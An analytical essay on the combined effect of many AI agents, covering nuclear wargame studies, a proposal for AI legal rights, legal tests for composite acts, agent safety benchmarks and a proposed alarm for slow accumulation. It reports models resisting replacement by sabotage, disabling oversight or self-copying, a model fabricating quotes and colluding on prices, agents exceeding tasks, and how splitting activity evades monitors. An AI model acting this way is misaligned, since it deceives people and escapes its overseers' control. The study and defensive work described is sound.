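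But each of these questions was separate, so the study could not show what happens when a rival responds. Even a small chance of nuclear use per action adds up over a long crisis. If each action independently had a 2% chance of being a nuclear strike, nearly half of games as long as Payne's would include one.

The answers were also unstable. Jensen and colleagues found that a model gave the same answer all five times for only 43% of the escalation questions, and for 24% it chose a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. Models threatened or used nuclear weapons in 31% of answers when advising North Korea and 10% when advising the United States, though some of this difference may reflect the countries' real policies. Still, a government that received a threat drafted with such a model's help might look for a strategy behind wording that would have been different on another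 run.

None of this shows that people would do better. *Did Kenneth Payne's nuclear AI study fuel a credibility crisis for Anthropic?*, an otherwise polemical blog post, rightly objects that Payne had no human players for comparison. Jensen and colleagues had none either. An earlier study by Lamparth and colleagues compared models with 214 national security experts in a crisis between the United States and China. *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026) quotes that study's conclusion that models' responses "can be more aggressive" than the experts' and change significantly with the scenario. Some models recommended a nuclear strike far less often when they reasoned in Japanese than in English.

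Simulations may also leave out dangers. NSI's *Playing the Adversary* (2026), a report on a wargame about defending the Arctic, found that states modelled by AI behaved highly rationally, which can understate the role of leaders' psychology and political volatility. A frightened president might be more cautious than a language model or much less cautious.

Seven of the nine nuclear-armed states have said in some form that humans will stay in control of decisions to use nuclear weapons, so models are more likely to influence a crisis through their advice and analysis. *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* argues that AI's effect on nuclear stability will depend fundamentally on second-strike capabilities, meaning a state's ability to retaliate after an attack. A government with that ability can check an alarming analysis before acting on it, as can any observer that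 is able to survive a mistake.

### Could people and AI systems fall into the same trap?

In *AI Rights for Human Safety*, Salib and Goldstein (2026) argue that people and future AI systems could end up in a similar conflict. They focus on artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning systems that are at least as capable as people at most valuable work and can carry out long plans. They think conflict is a risk if such a system has goals that differ from people's, can reason about what others will do, and has moderate power. The level of power matters because a much weaker system could not fight people, and a much stronger one might have no reason to fear them.

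Under current law, an AI system is its developer's property. Suppose a company finds that its system shares only 40% of the company's goals, while a replacement would share 80%. The company will want to retrain the system or switch it off. Either would stop the system from pursuing its goals, so it has a reason to resist. The company would see this resistance as proof that the system is dangerous and try harder to stop it, perhaps with the government's help.

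Salib and Goldstein point to signs of this in existing models. In experiments, versions of Claude and GPT-4 that expected to be replaced by systems with other goals sometimes made deliberate mistakes, or tried to disable oversight or copy themselves elsewhere. Because the situations were staged, they are better evidence that models can behave this way than of how often they would.

The argument is that both sides are in a prisoner's dilemma. Some invented payoffs show why, with the humans' payoff first:

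| | AI stays peaceful | AI attacks |
|---|---|---|
| **Humans stay peaceful** | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| **Humans attack** | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

If the AI stays peaceful, the humans get 4 by attacking and 3 by not attacking. If the AI attacks, they get 1 by attacking and 0 by not attacking. The AI faces the same payoffs, so both attack and get 1, although both would get 3 if neither attacked. They would fight even if they understood each other perfectly, which makes this problem harder than the one on Anthropic's shared server, where an explanation could help.

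Salib and Goldstein therefore propose to change the payoffs by letting AI systems make contracts, own property and sue for harm. People might, for example, provide computing power in return for a cure for a disease. Neither side could rely on a contract that only promised peace, because the side that was attacked might not survive to sue. But courts could enforce many small trades, and a war would destroy the profits from all future ones.

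They doubt that a right not to be switched off would be enough. People could not credibly promise to honour it as AI systems grew more powerful, and it would help one side only at the other's expense. Threatening to punish AI systems for bad behaviour would not help much, since a system that already expects to be shut down has little more to lose.

In the example above, suppose that trade adds T to each side's payoff when both are peaceful. Each side then does better by staying peaceful if it thinks the other will too with probability above 1/T. If trade is worth 2, each side needs to be more than 50% confident. If it is worth 10, just over 10% is enough. Trade therefore makes peace possible between two fairly suspicious parties, but even after the change in the law, a side that reads the other as hostile and is nearly certain of an attack will still strike first.

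The proposal has other weaknesses. An AI system that can earn money and own property can also become more powerful, which may frighten the people it trades with. *Consider granting AIs freedom*, an essay sympathetic to the idea, admits that giving AI systems legal rights in response to signs of misalignment looks risky. A developer might also reasonably prefer to build systems that do not resist shutdown, or that are too weak to resist successfully, and would then have no need to bargain with them.

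Trade also requires people to have something to sell. Salib and Goldstein think people could still have something to sell even if AI became better at every task, because an AI system might gain by concentrating on its most valuable work and paying people to do the rest. They accept that a system powerful enough to overcome humanity reliably might need nothing from people, and that the rights they propose would not remove every risk of conflict. Giving every AI system the goals its owners want would not remove every risk either, since two groups of people with opposing interests could each have an obedient AI and still go to war.

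## When law treats a series of acts as one act

International law, harassment law and environmental law each have a test, older than AI agents, for whether many small acts add up to one wrong. The tests differ most on whether hundreds of agents count as one actor, a question that any dispute over a fleet will raise.

### Composite acts by states

In 2001 the International Law Commission, a United Nations body of legal experts, adopted articles on when states are responsible for breaking international law. The articles are not a treaty and do not bind states, but international courts often refer to them. Article 15 covers breaches made up of a series of acts "defined in aggregate as wrongful".

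This covers only obligations that are about a whole pattern of conduct, according to the commission's commentary, which is reprinted in a United Nations collection of materials on the articles. Examples are the bans on genocide and apartheid, and trade agreements that forbid systematic discrimination. The commentary describes apartheid as a different kind of wrong from individual acts of racial discrimination, however many there are.

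Article 15 sets no minimum number of acts, because that depends on the rule the state has broken. The breach occurs with the act that makes the series sufficient to break the rule, and it then dates back to the first act. Suppose a treaty forbade states to overload each other's public databases, and one database could answer 4,000 requests an hour. If a state's agents sent 5,000 at a steady rate over an hour, the breach would occur with the 4,001st request, after 48 minutes, but would cover the whole period from the first request. Twenty minutes in, nobody could have said whether a breach was under way, because there would have been none if the agents had stopped at 3,900.

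Whether intent matters also depends on the rule. Genocide requires an intent to destroy a group, but a treaty could forbid overloading a database regardless of intent.

A pattern can also serve merely as evidence. A single act of racial discrimination by a state is wrongful, although it may take a series to show that officials had no legitimate reason for any of them. Under US law on spoofing, one order can be an offence, and the pattern helps to prove intent. When Ireland complained about Britain's treatment of detainees in Northern Ireland, the European Court of Human Rights said that a practice consists of breaches "sufficiently numerous and inter-connected" to form a pattern, but held that the practice was not a violation separate from those breaches.

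If the pattern is only evidence, someone accusing a fleet still has to point to at least one wrongful step. A composite act could consist entirely of steps that are lawful on their own, but only if some rule forbids them taken together.

### Adding up small attacks

The United Nations Charter allows a state to defend itself by force against an "armed attack", a term that the International Court of Justice reserves for the gravest uses of force. A state that has suffered many smaller incidents may argue that together they amount to an armed attack. Lawyers call this argument "accumulation of events" and disagree about whether it is legally valid.

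In 1986, the International Court of Justice touched on whether a series of acts can together count as an armed attack. Nicaragua had brought a case against the United States, which said it had been helping Nicaragua's neighbours defend themselves. The court found Nicaragua responsible for some incursions into Honduras and Costa Rica, but it knew so little about their circumstances and possible motives that it found it hard to say whether they amounted, "singly or collectively", to an armed attack. It rejected the American defence partly because the neighbours had not acted as if they were under armed attack. El Salvador, for example, publicly declared itself under armed attack only in August 1984, years after the United States had begun to act.

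The United States had stopped economic aid to Nicaragua, cut the quota for Nicaraguan sugar by 90% and then banned trade. Nicaragua's lawyers admitted that some of these measures were lawful in themselves but argued that they added up to unlawful intervention. The court disagreed, but found that the trade ban broke a treaty between the two countries.

In 2003 the International Court of Justice ruled on American attacks on Iranian oil platforms in the Persian Gulf. The first American attack, in October 1987, followed a missile strike on the *Sea Isle City*, a US-flagged tanker. The United States also cited mines that had struck two ships, shots fired at its helicopters, and an Iranian vessel that it said it had caught laying mines. The court found that the United States had not proved that Iran fired the missile. Even assuming, for the sake of argument, that Iran was responsible for all these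 incidents, the court found that they did not amount to an armed attack, "even taken cumulatively". The missile had allegedly come from more than 100 kilometres away, too far to have been aimed at that ship, and nothing showed that the mines were meant specifically for American vessels.

In both cases the court was willing to consider the incidents together, but it did not say what would be enough. A piece in JUSTICE, a lawyers' association's magazine, argues that courts should judge an armed group's actions as a whole rather than one by one, because otherwise a group could raid a country every week without ever giving it the right to respond with force. But this approach could let a government combine years of minor grievances, some of them blamed on the wrong state, and call them an attack. The court also warned that widespread reports of an event may all come from one source, in which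 case their number adds nothing to the evidence. The clinic's contractor makes the same mistake by counting dependent clues as separate ones.

### Harassment by a company's computer

The UK Parliament's *Protection from Harassment Act 1997* prohibits a "course of conduct" that amounts to harassment if the person responsible knows, or ought to know, that it does. A person ought to know this if a reasonable person with the same information would think so. The person has a defence if the conduct was reasonable in the circumstances.

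The UK Parliament requires conduct on at least two occasions for stalking or harassment of a single victim. Two incidents may not be enough if they have little to do with each other. In its guidance *Stalking or Harassment*, the Crown Prosecution Service tells prosecutors in England and Wales to ask whether the incidents are connected in type and context. The incidents can be of different kinds, and prosecutors need not prove a motive, though a common motive or behaviour may connect them. A few incidents spread over a long time make a weak case.

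In Ferguson v British Gas, the court considered how this applies to an automated system. Lisa Ferguson had moved to another gas supplier in 2006, but for months British Gas kept sending her bills and threats to cut off her supply, sue her and report her to credit agencies. She wrote and telephoned repeatedly. Staff apologised and promised the letters would stop, but more came.

British Gas asked the Court of Appeal to throw out Ferguson's claim, arguing among other things that a computer had generated the letters. Pinsent Masons' *Debt collection can be harassment* reports Lord Justice Jacob's reply that "real people are responsible for programming and entering material into the computer". The company also argued that she had to identify a responsible individual, but the court provisionally thought she did not. Nearly Legal's *The Gas Man Cometh* (2009) explains that, on the court's view,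 a company knows what its employees know even if its senior managers do not, and the company would have to show that it did not know. The barristers' summary in 5RB's *Ferguson v British Gas Trading Ltd* adds that the Act has no defence of "accidental" harassment.

British Gas then settled, so the court never decided whether the company had harassed her. The ruling is still a useful guide to automated conduct. One polite demand for payment would have been unobjectionable, but the letters were potentially unlawful because the system kept sending them, with threats, after the customer had explained the mistake.

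### Effects that count whoever caused them

The National Environmental Policy Act of 1969 requires US federal agencies to study the environmental effects of major actions before taking them. Regulations from 1978 required agencies to include an action's cumulative impact, meaning its effect when added to other past, present and reasonably foreseeable actions, whoever carried them out. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Cumulative impact* (2010) stated that such an impact could come from "individually minor but collectively significant actions". An agency deciding whether to let a landowner drain part of a marsh would have to consider the draining already done by nine unrelated landowners.

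This test does not require a wrongdoer or intent. It also does not prohibit any action, because the Act requires an agency to consider the effects but does not dictate its decision.

A 2020 revision repealed the definition, and under the version in the Code of Federal Regulations (2021), agencies also had to leave out effects that "would occur regardless of the proposed action". The government restored the definition in 2022. Then the Council on Environmental Quality's *Removal of National Environmental Policy Act Implementing Regulations* (2025) removed all of the council's regulations under the Act, effective 11 April 2025. The council, part of the president's office, confirmed the removal in a final rule of the same name in January 2026. It did so because President Trump had revoked the 1977 order directing it to write binding regulations, and it thought it might have no power to issue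 them without that order.

The Council on Environmental Quality received about 108,000 submissions on the removal, none of which changed its conclusion. About 90,000 were form letters from organised campaigns, and about 457 were unique public comments.

The Act remains in force, and agencies now follow their own procedures. The Harvard Environmental and Energy Law Program's *Federal Environmental Justice Tracker* reports that several agencies significantly narrowed their requirements in July 2025, in some cases replacing regulations with guidance that does not bind them. In May 2025, the Supreme Court had ruled that judges should defer substantially to agencies' reasonable conclusions in these reviews. An agency that looks only at its own project is therefore less likely than before to break a binding rule or lose in court.

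### The tests compared

| Test | What links the acts | How many | Is intent required? | Who judges, and from what viewpoint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Composite act (Article 15) | One responsible state, and a rule that forbids the total | As many as that rule requires | Only if that rule requires it | A court, looking back over the whole series |
| Accumulation of events (disputed) | One attacking state and one victim state | No set number, but the total must be grave | Unsettled, though the court looked for signs that the attacks were aimed at the victim | The victim state acts first and must later prove its case to a court, which also considers how it behaved at the time |
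| Course of conduct (UK harassment law) | One person or company responsible, one victim, and a connection in type and context | At least two occasions | No, if the harasser ought to have known | A court, asking what a reasonable person with the same information would think |
| Cumulative impact (US regulations of 1978, now removed) | An effect on the same environment, whoever causes it | No set number | No | The agency deciding on the next action, looking ahead |

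The harassment row describes the ordinary case of one victim. With two or more victims, one occasion for each is enough, but the harasser must intend to make someone do something they have no duty to do, or to stop someone from doing something they are entitled or required to do.

### Five thousand requests from 400 agents

Suppose 400 agents send 5,000 requests in one hour to a foreign government's public database of company accounts. One company operates all the agents, but each works for a different user and makes 12 or 13 requests. The agents ask only for public records, and none tries to exploit a flaw. The database can answer only 4,000 requests an hour, so it slows down and some requests fail.

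Under Article 15, the number of agents hardly matters. If a government ministry ran all 400, they would be acting for one state. A private company's agents would not be acting for a state unless their conduct could be attributed to one for some other reason, such as the state adopting it as its own. Even the ministry would be breaking international law only if a rule like the invented treaty forbade it to overload the database.

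The accumulation argument fails for the same reason if the operator is private, and it would fail anyway because a slow database is far from the gravest use of force. The requests were directed at this database, while the court could not say the same of the mines in the Gulf. But the agents chose the database because it held the accounts they wanted, not because of who owned it. Officials who treated the slowdown as a technical nuisance that morning would also struggle to persuade a court months later that they had been under attack.

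Harassment law would not help the foreign government either, because the victim has to be an individual. The case would look much more like Ferguson's if a volunteer ran the database from home, every failed request set off an alarm on the volunteer's phone, and the volunteer had already asked the operator twice to stop. The volunteer could then point to the operator's whole course of conduct, all 5,000 requests, and to the two complaints. The operator could still argue that fetching public records for its customers was reasonable.

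Each user, by contrast, knows about only one errand, and a reasonable person who knew only that would not think a dozen page requests were harassment. The users' errands also have no common purpose. So the 400 agents look like one actor when a court considers what the operator knew, but like separate actors when it considers what the users knew.

Under the 1978 environmental test, whether the agents are one actor or 400 makes no difference, because the test adds up effects from everyone. Under the 2020 wording, the answer would depend entirely on what counts as the action. If each agent's requests are a separate action, no agent's requests count, because the database would still receive at least 4,987 requests without that agent and the overload "would occur regardless". If the action is the operator's whole fleet, the requests do count, since there would be no overload without them.

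The closest parallel to an environmental review would be the database's owner deciding how many agents to admit. The owner could count the load from every fleet without accusing anyone. But a court would still need another way to decide who should pay for the hour when the database was slow.

### Who answers for the total

The operator is the most natural candidate, because it is the only party that runs all 400 agents and can see what they do together. The ruling in Ferguson's case supports this, since British Gas could not avoid the claim by blaming its computer or by showing that no single employee knew all the facts. Card and Molloy (2016), in *Protection from harassment or stalking*, confirm that a company can also be the defendant in a criminal case under the 1997 Act.

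An operator might reply that its users are responsible for the requests and that it only supplied the tool. The Act partly answers this by treating a person's conduct as also the conduct of anyone who helped with it. What the helper ought to have known depends on what was foreseeable when it gave the help, and an operator that had received two complaints could foresee more failed requests. But Parliament was thinking of people who help other people, and it is uncertain whether a court would treat running an agent the same way.

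More recent law takes the same approach as the British Gas ruling. In 2024 a tribunal in British Columbia made Air Canada compensate a customer whom its website's chatbot had misinformed, and rejected the suggestion that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. Since January 2026, California has barred defendants that developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing, as a defense, that the system caused the harm autonomously. Neither the tribunal's decision nor the California rule covers how to add up hundreds of small contributions, each made for a different customer.

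Salib and Goldstein propose letting AI systems own property and make contracts. If a law did this and also made each agent answerable for its own conduct, the database's owner might face 400 defendants, each responsible for a dozen harmless requests. The owner would be better off with a single defendant, the operator that could have slowed all the agents down.

Responsibility is hardest to assign when the fleet has several operators. Suppose ten companies each run 40 of the agents and send 500 requests. If any one of them withdrew, the database would still receive 4,500 requests, more than it can answer. Each company could truthfully say that its requests alone would have done no harm and that it did not know about the others. The law of state responsibility offers little help by analogy, because it starts from the principle that each state answers for its own wrongful conduct. Unless the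 companies had acted together or broken a limit set for them, the database's owner might have no one to hold responsible for the overload.

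## How to evaluate the total

Deciding who should pay for an overloaded database requires measuring the agents' combined effect on it. Several recent tests cover an agent's whole run, or the behaviour of a group, instead of single steps. They measure whether the agents did harm, broke rules or failed their users, but not how their activity looked to the people it affected.

### Tests of whole runs

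*AgentHazard* (April 2026) contains 2,653 tasks for agents that operate a computer. Each task hides a harmful objective inside a routine job such as debugging, and every step toward it looks like ordinary maintenance. The agent typically finds an unfinished file and a failing check, and can pass the check only by filling in something harmful.

A judge model, Gemini 3 Flash, classified each run as harmful or not based on its record up to a given step. For Qwen2.5-Coder running in the agent program IFlow, the judge classified 23% of runs as harmful after the first step, 56% after the second and 68% after the third, so a tester who looked only at first steps would have missed most of the harmful runs. The rate of harm also depended heavily on the program running the model. Kimi K2 carried out the harmful objective in 25% of tasks in Claude Code, 71% in OpenClaw and 90% in IFlow, so a developer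 who tests a model alone learns little about how safe the finished product will be.

The benchmark also tested four safety filters, which read the task descriptions without seeing the agent act. None of the filters flagged more than 5% of tasks from the first step alone. Given all the steps, the best one flagged 27% and the others 15–17%. Every task in the set is harmful, so a filter that flagged everything would score 100%. The results therefore don't show how often a filter would flag a harmless agent, which the clinic's patients would want to know. The tasks are also short. Fewer than half have four or more steps, while the clinic's assistants load the page 96,000 times a day.

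*When Benign Inputs Lead to Severe Harms* (Jones, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes AutoElicit, a system that slightly rewords an ordinary computer task. Judge models check that the new wording is realistic and harmless, and then an agent carries out the task. If nothing goes wrong, AutoElicit analyzes the run and tries another wording, up to ten times. In one case, a user asked for an account with limited privileges, and the agent turned on password logins for the whole machine, making it easier to attack.

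With Claude Haiku 4.5, AutoElicit found a harmful run for up to 72.5% of its starting points in operating-system tasks and 60.8% in tasks that used several applications. The original wording of these tasks had led to no harm in repeated runs. These percentages measure how often a deliberate search for harmful runs succeeds, and ordinary users would encounter harm much less often. Many of the wordings that led to harm were vague, such as a request to clean up files that led the agent to delete too much.

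The automatic evaluator also reported more harm than human reviewers confirmed, which matters for any test of this kind. Three researchers reviewed a sample of the harms it reported and confirmed 79.5% of them, but they agreed with 98% of its harmless verdicts. On a set of severe operating-system cases with Claude Opus 4.5, the evaluator reported success for 93% of starting points, but the researchers confirmed only 57%.

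Jones and colleagues count a series of harmless-looking steps only if the outcome is unsafe and the agent was deliberately working towards it. The steps taken by the clinic's assistants would not count, because none of the assistants is trying to slow the page down.

Another approach is to look at what the agent leaves behind. Lia and Dipta (2026), in *Exploring the Hidden Cost of the World Around AI Agents*, added everyday hazards to tasks in simulated apps, such as an error message that left it unclear whether a payment or booking had gone through, or a message from an acquaintance asking for something the user did not want. With all the hazards present, the average success rate of 16 models fell from 69.5% to 31.3%, and Claude Fable 5.1's fell from 96.6% to 56.0%.

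Lia and Dipta's grader checks the databases at the end of the run and the full list of the agent's actions, so it can catch a request that took effect twice, or a change to an app unrelated to the task, even when the agent finished its job. That is close to what an affected website needs, but the grader measures harm to the user. If an assistant booked two appointments by mistake, it would record a failure for the patient but not the slot the clinic lost.

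*Documented AI Agent Incidents*, METR's catalogue of 44 cases from evaluations and real use, also judges agents against what their users wanted. METR, which evaluates AI models, scores each case on how far the agent knowingly exceeded its task and how hard it tried to hide this. An assistant that overloaded a clinic while doing exactly what its user had asked would score nothing on either scale.

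### Tests of groups

*Toward a Science of AI Agent Societies* (Lee, Bu and colleagues, 2026) argues that tests of individual members can't reliably predict how a group will behave, and suggests that platforms audit groups directly. A few researchers have begun such audits.

Willis, Zhao and colleagues (2026) studied groups of up to 256 agents in *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents*. They had in mind a case much like the clinic's, in which many people's assistants share a service with limited capacity and cannot talk to each other. Three small models wrote a total of 9,216 strategies for simple games, and the researchers ran the strategies in those games. In one game, players harvest a resource that grows back. Each player can take a modest share or twice as much, and sees only how many others took the smaller share in the previous round. If everyone takes the larger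 share at the start, the resource is gone for good.

Some models' groups did much better than others. Willis and colleagues then simulated users who copied whichever setup had earned their acquaintances more. In larger groups, this led to mostly selfish strategies and poor results for everyone. The measure is the players' total earnings, so the game has no equivalent of the clinic, which owns the resource and wonders why it is disappearing.

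AI developers publish a system card with each major model, a long document on how they tested it. Anderson found in August 2026 that these cards contained almost no tests of models in groups. The exceptions were some basic capability tests in Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 and Vending-Bench Arena, a business simulation by Andon Labs. In the simulation, models run competing vending machines for a simulated year, and each tries to make the most money. According to TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks*, Opus 5 made up rival quotes when it negotiated with suppliers and proposed or joined schemes to coordinate prices. Any complaint to management got the same automatic reply.

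A month later, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 again tested groups for capability. Five agents rebuilding a computer program together reached a given score in half the time one agent needed, but used more computing. The card also includes a safety audit with about 4,100 investigations of each model. The audit measures some behavior that the operators of an affected website would care about, such as contacting third parties without permission and probing the limits of a system without reason. But Anthropic scores each investigation separately and averages the results, so the audit doesn't show what 4,100 agents would do to one website on the same morning.

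*Avalon-M1* (2026) trained a model by rewarding groups of agents for what they achieved together, then checked whether this made the model dangerous. No agent took control from humans or joined a cyberattack, and at least 99% of the agents playing engineers refused to sign a falsified safety report. These results are encouraging, but they cover acts that are plainly wrong on their own and don't show what such agents would do with a thousand permitted acts. *HARP* (2026) comes closer to evaluating the total. It compares the harm done by one part of a group with the harm done by the whole, and distinguishes hostile agents from harmless ones that all fail in the same way.

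None of these tests measures how the footprint looks to the party affected. Anthropic's experiment with three agents on one server comes closest, because Anthropic reported that the agents formed a hostile view of each other. But those agents were part of the fight, and the experiment scored how it ended. It did not measure when an outsider would have called it an attack.

### A proposed test of how the total looks

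The following test is only a proposal. People and AI models would read a log of what a fleet did to a target, mixed in with logs from ordinary users and real attackers, and say which logs look hostile.

The tester first has to choose the unit, which is one operator, one target and one period. For the clinic, that might be all the assistants one company runs, the booking site, and one working day. The choice can decide the result, because a two-minute burst is hidden in a daily total and slow probing over weeks is hidden in an hourly one, so it makes sense to use at least two periods. The tester should also fix the unit before seeing any logs, since anyone who tries enough combinations of target and period will find one that looks sinister.

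Grouping the agents by operator is simple, but one operator's fleet may serve a thousand unrelated purposes. *Causal Foundations of Collective Agency* (2026) offers a formal test of whether a group of agents behaves like a single agent with a goal of its own. The test could help determine whether the fleet had a common purpose, but a tester doesn't need it to decide which agents to group together, because an observer can suspect a common purpose whether or not there is one. A tester could also add up the effects of all operators' agents on the target, as the old US environmental rules did with effects on a marsh.

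Next, the tester runs the fleet against a copy of the target and keeps only what the target's own server would record. That includes the times, addresses and contents of the requests, the names the visitors gave, and the server's answers, but not the users' instructions or the agents' reasoning. If some requests went through a relay such as a web archive, the log should show the relay's address. The copy has to be closed off from the internet. Anthropic found in internal testing that a model with an unrestricted tool for fetching web pages could run its own code through public third-party services, so a test with internet access could leave traces on somebody else's website.

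The tester then mixes in logs from ordinary visitors and from known attackers. The ordinary logs should include some innocent crowds, such as people rushing to claim benefits, and the attackers' logs should include plans that someone split up on purpose. All three kinds need to be similar in length and volume, or the raters will learn to treat large logs as hostile. Without the ordinary logs, the test would have the same gap as *AgentHazard*, and a rater who suspected everyone would score well.

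### Who rates the logs, and how

Raters see one log at a time, without knowing its source. They estimate the probability that it shows intent to harm, and say whether they would ignore the visitors, contact them, slow them down, block them or call the authorities. Their choice of response matters because their probability estimate depends on how many attackers they expect. If a third of the logs in the test come from attackers, a rating of 50% means that the log has only doubled the odds of hostile intent. On a real website where one log in 10,000 comes from attackers, the same doubling would give a probability of about 0.02%.

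People should do some of the rating, because most of those who will have to interpret a footprint are people. But human raters are slow and expensive. Testing four fleets, each at four sizes and four lengths, with 30 ratings of every version, would take 1,920 ratings. Nobody should rate two versions of the same fleet, because their first impression would influence the second rating. Each person could therefore rate at most four fleet logs, so the test would need at least 480 people, who would also have to rate ordinary and hostile logs.

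AI models could fill in most of the grid if people rated enough of it to check the models' ratings. Anthropic notes that on one research benchmark, changing the judge model can shift scores by 10 to 25 points out of 100 without changing which system comes first. The comparison between two fleets is therefore more trustworthy than either score. Models may also be biased towards their own kind. Claude Mythos 5.1 graded bad behaviour about 0.1 points out of 10 more leniently when told that another copy of Claude was responsible. That effect is tiny, and hiding the source should help, but Anderson's advice that monitors should come from a different model family than the agents they watch seems sensible for raters too.

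The tester can plot the median rating against the number of steps and the number of agents, and report where it passes 50%, the point at which a typical observer changes their mind. Suppose the median rating at the clinic never exceeds 5% for one assistant, reaches 30% by the end of the day for a hundred, and passes 50% after 40 minutes for a thousand. If the rating for a thousand human patients never exceeds 35%, the difference between the two crowds would come from something about the assistants, such as their timing or their addresses, rather than the number of visits.

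The median is not enough by itself. If a tenth of contractors would block the fleet after ten minutes, a company whose assistants visit 500 clinics should expect about 50 blocks by then. The evaluation also needs a curve for the attackers' logs. If observers become suspicious of patients and attackers at the same point, they are reacting to traffic in general, and their suspicion doesn't help tell the two apart.

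Once the tester knows that a fleet looks hostile, it helps to find out why. In *A Diagnostic Framework for AI Agent Behavior*, Zhang, Zhang and Sun (2026) suggest that a pattern probably comes from the model itself if it stays the same when the instructions, roles and incentives change, and from how people have set the model up if it shifts. The clinic's assistants, for example, might no longer reload all at once if each had a different instruction about when to check.

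### Measuring harm separately

How frightening a log looks may not match how much damage the activity did, so the tester should measure harm without using the ratings, by running the copy of the target with and without the fleet and comparing the results. For the clinic, the comparison would cover page load times, failed requests, the hours the contractor spends on the problem, and the number of patients who get an appointment.

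| | Observers do not suspect an attack | Observers suspect an attack |
|---|---|---|
| **No harm** | One assistant checks the clinic's page | Researchers scan the whole internet with harmless probes, and a few recipients threaten to retaliate |
| **Harm** | Crawlers knock museum collections offline, but most of the museums blame indifference | People claiming benefits crash the Australian portal, and a minister announces a cyberattack |

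Combined traffic that looks hostile but does little harm needs a better explanation. If the traffic does harm without looking hostile, the agents need to send less of it, however politely they behave. A single score that combined harm with suspicion would hide this difference.

Some harms are easy to leave out of the total. *ATBench* (2026), a benchmark for judging agents' runs, includes unfair allocation of resources and missed opportunities among its types of harm, along with more obvious ones such as damage to privacy, security and health. Lee and colleagues give the example of agents that work for well-resourced users and take all the appointment slots. A clinic would fill the same number of appointments and its web page might never slow down, but patients without an assistant would no longer get appointments.

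The tester also has to list any steps that broke a rule, because neither the ratings nor the harm will reliably reveal them. The agents that attacked the US Department of Education's statistics site achieved nothing, and an observer who skimmed 200,000 requests could easily have missed the one that contained database code.

### An alarm for slow accumulation

The rating test happens in advance. While agents are running, an operator or a site needs something quicker that can notice many mildly odd steps. A standard tool is the cumulative-sum statistic, which the British statistician E. S. Page introduced in 1954 for quality control:

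S_t = max(0, S_{t−1} + x_t − k), with an alarm when S_t is above h

Here x_t is how suspicious step t looks on its own, and k is an allowance a little above the normal score. The running total S starts at 0 and rises whenever a step scores more than k. Ordinary steps lower it, but never below 0, so a long innocent history cannot offset later suspicious steps. If x_t is the logarithm of a step's likelihood ratio, k can be 0, and S adds up evidence much as Bayes' rule does.

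Suppose that a statistics site scores each request from 0 to 10. Ordinary requests average 3, with a standard deviation of 1, and the site refuses any single request that scores 7 or more. It sets k at 3.5 and h at 4. A visitor then does the following:

| Step | What the visitor does | Score (x_t) | Running total (S_t) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Opens the list of tables | 3 | 0 |
| 2 | Guesses the number of a table | 5 | 1.5 |
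| 3 | Downloads a table | 3 | 1.0 |
| 4 | Asks for the same table for another year | 4 | 1.5 |
| 5 | Leaves the year blank | 5 | 3.0 |
| 6 | Opens the help page | 3 | 2.5 |
| 7 | Repeats a request that failed | 4 | 3.0 |
| 8 | Enters 999 as the year | 5 | 4.5 (alarm) |
| 9 | Tries another year | 4 | 5.0 |
| 10 | Guesses the number of another table | 5 | 6.5 |

No step comes near the refusal limit of 7, but the alarm goes off at step 8 because the scores have stayed above normal for a while. This does not mean that the visitor is hostile, as agents looking for public figures have produced very similar sequences.

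A higher h gives fewer false alarms but a later warning. If the scores are independent and normally distributed, and a suspicious run averages 4 instead of 3, the figures are approximately:

| Alarm level (h) | Ordinary steps between false alarms | Suspicious steps before the alarm |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 120 | 6 |
| 4 | 340 | 8 |
| 5 | 930 | 10 |
| 6 | 2,600 | 12 |
| 8 | 19,000 | 16 |

Raising h by 1 delays the alarm by about two steps and makes false alarms two to three times rarer. The delay is worth it for a busy site. At 96,000 ordinary requests a day, an h of 4 would produce nearly 300 false alarms daily and an h of 8 about five. Waiting for eight more requests makes no difference when the problem is an overload, but it could make the alarm too late to stop a theft, so the site should also keep its limit on single steps.

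An agent's steps depend on each other, so their scores rise and fall together and set off more false alarms than the table predicts. To reduce these, a site can replay its past traffic and raise h until the number of alarms is manageable. An intruder who keeps the average score below 3.5 will rarely set off the alarm, however long the visit lasts.

An operator could combine the alarm and the rating test by running the statistic on its own outgoing requests and setting h so that the alarm normally sounds before the median observer would see an attack. The operator's staff, who know what the agents are for, would then look at the footprint first.

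### Nobody holds all the logs

A serious practical objection is that no one can see the total. An operator can see what its own agents send to every website, but not what other companies' agents send to the same sites. A website's owner can see every visit to that site, but not what the visitors do elsewhere.

Splitting a log can prevent the alarm from going off. If the ten steps above had come from ten agents, and the site had kept a separate total for each, no total would have risen above 1.5. If two sites had received five steps each, in the same order, the first would have finished at 3.0 and the second at 4.0. Neither total is above 4, although the combined total reaches 6.5.

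The two sites could fix this without exchanging their logs. The first could pass on its total of 3.0, and the second would start from there and sound the alarm at step 8, just as a single site would. But they would need a way to know that the visitors belonged together, and most agents don't provide one. *Decomposition Attacks Across Unlinkable Identities* (2026) points out that a monitor is limited by the history it can see, and that a cluster of similar visitors may be one coalition or several independent users. If both would leave the same log, the sites can't tell which it is, however much they share.

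Observers who have each read part of the evidence may also fail to combine it because they talk mostly about what they already share. Anthropic gave groups of four agents a decision in which the facts they all knew pointed to the wrong answer and facts known to only one agent each pointed to the right one. With most models, the groups chose correctly in only 17–36% of cases, although one agent with all the facts was right nearly every time. Groups of Mythos 5 agents chose correctly in about 85% of cases. If several sites pool their records, one observer should probably read the whole collection.

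### Privacy, test-wise agents and different observers

Anyone who reads a clinic's logs can see who was looking for a doctor. A tester can avoid most of this privacy problem by using a copy of the site with invented patients, and by replacing real network addresses with labels such as "data centre" or "home connection", which keep the clue an observer would use without identifying the person. Logs of real visitors are harder to replace, because invented innocent traffic may be tidier than real traffic. A site could ask volunteers to book appointments on the copy, or let raters read the real logs on its premises and take away only their ratings.

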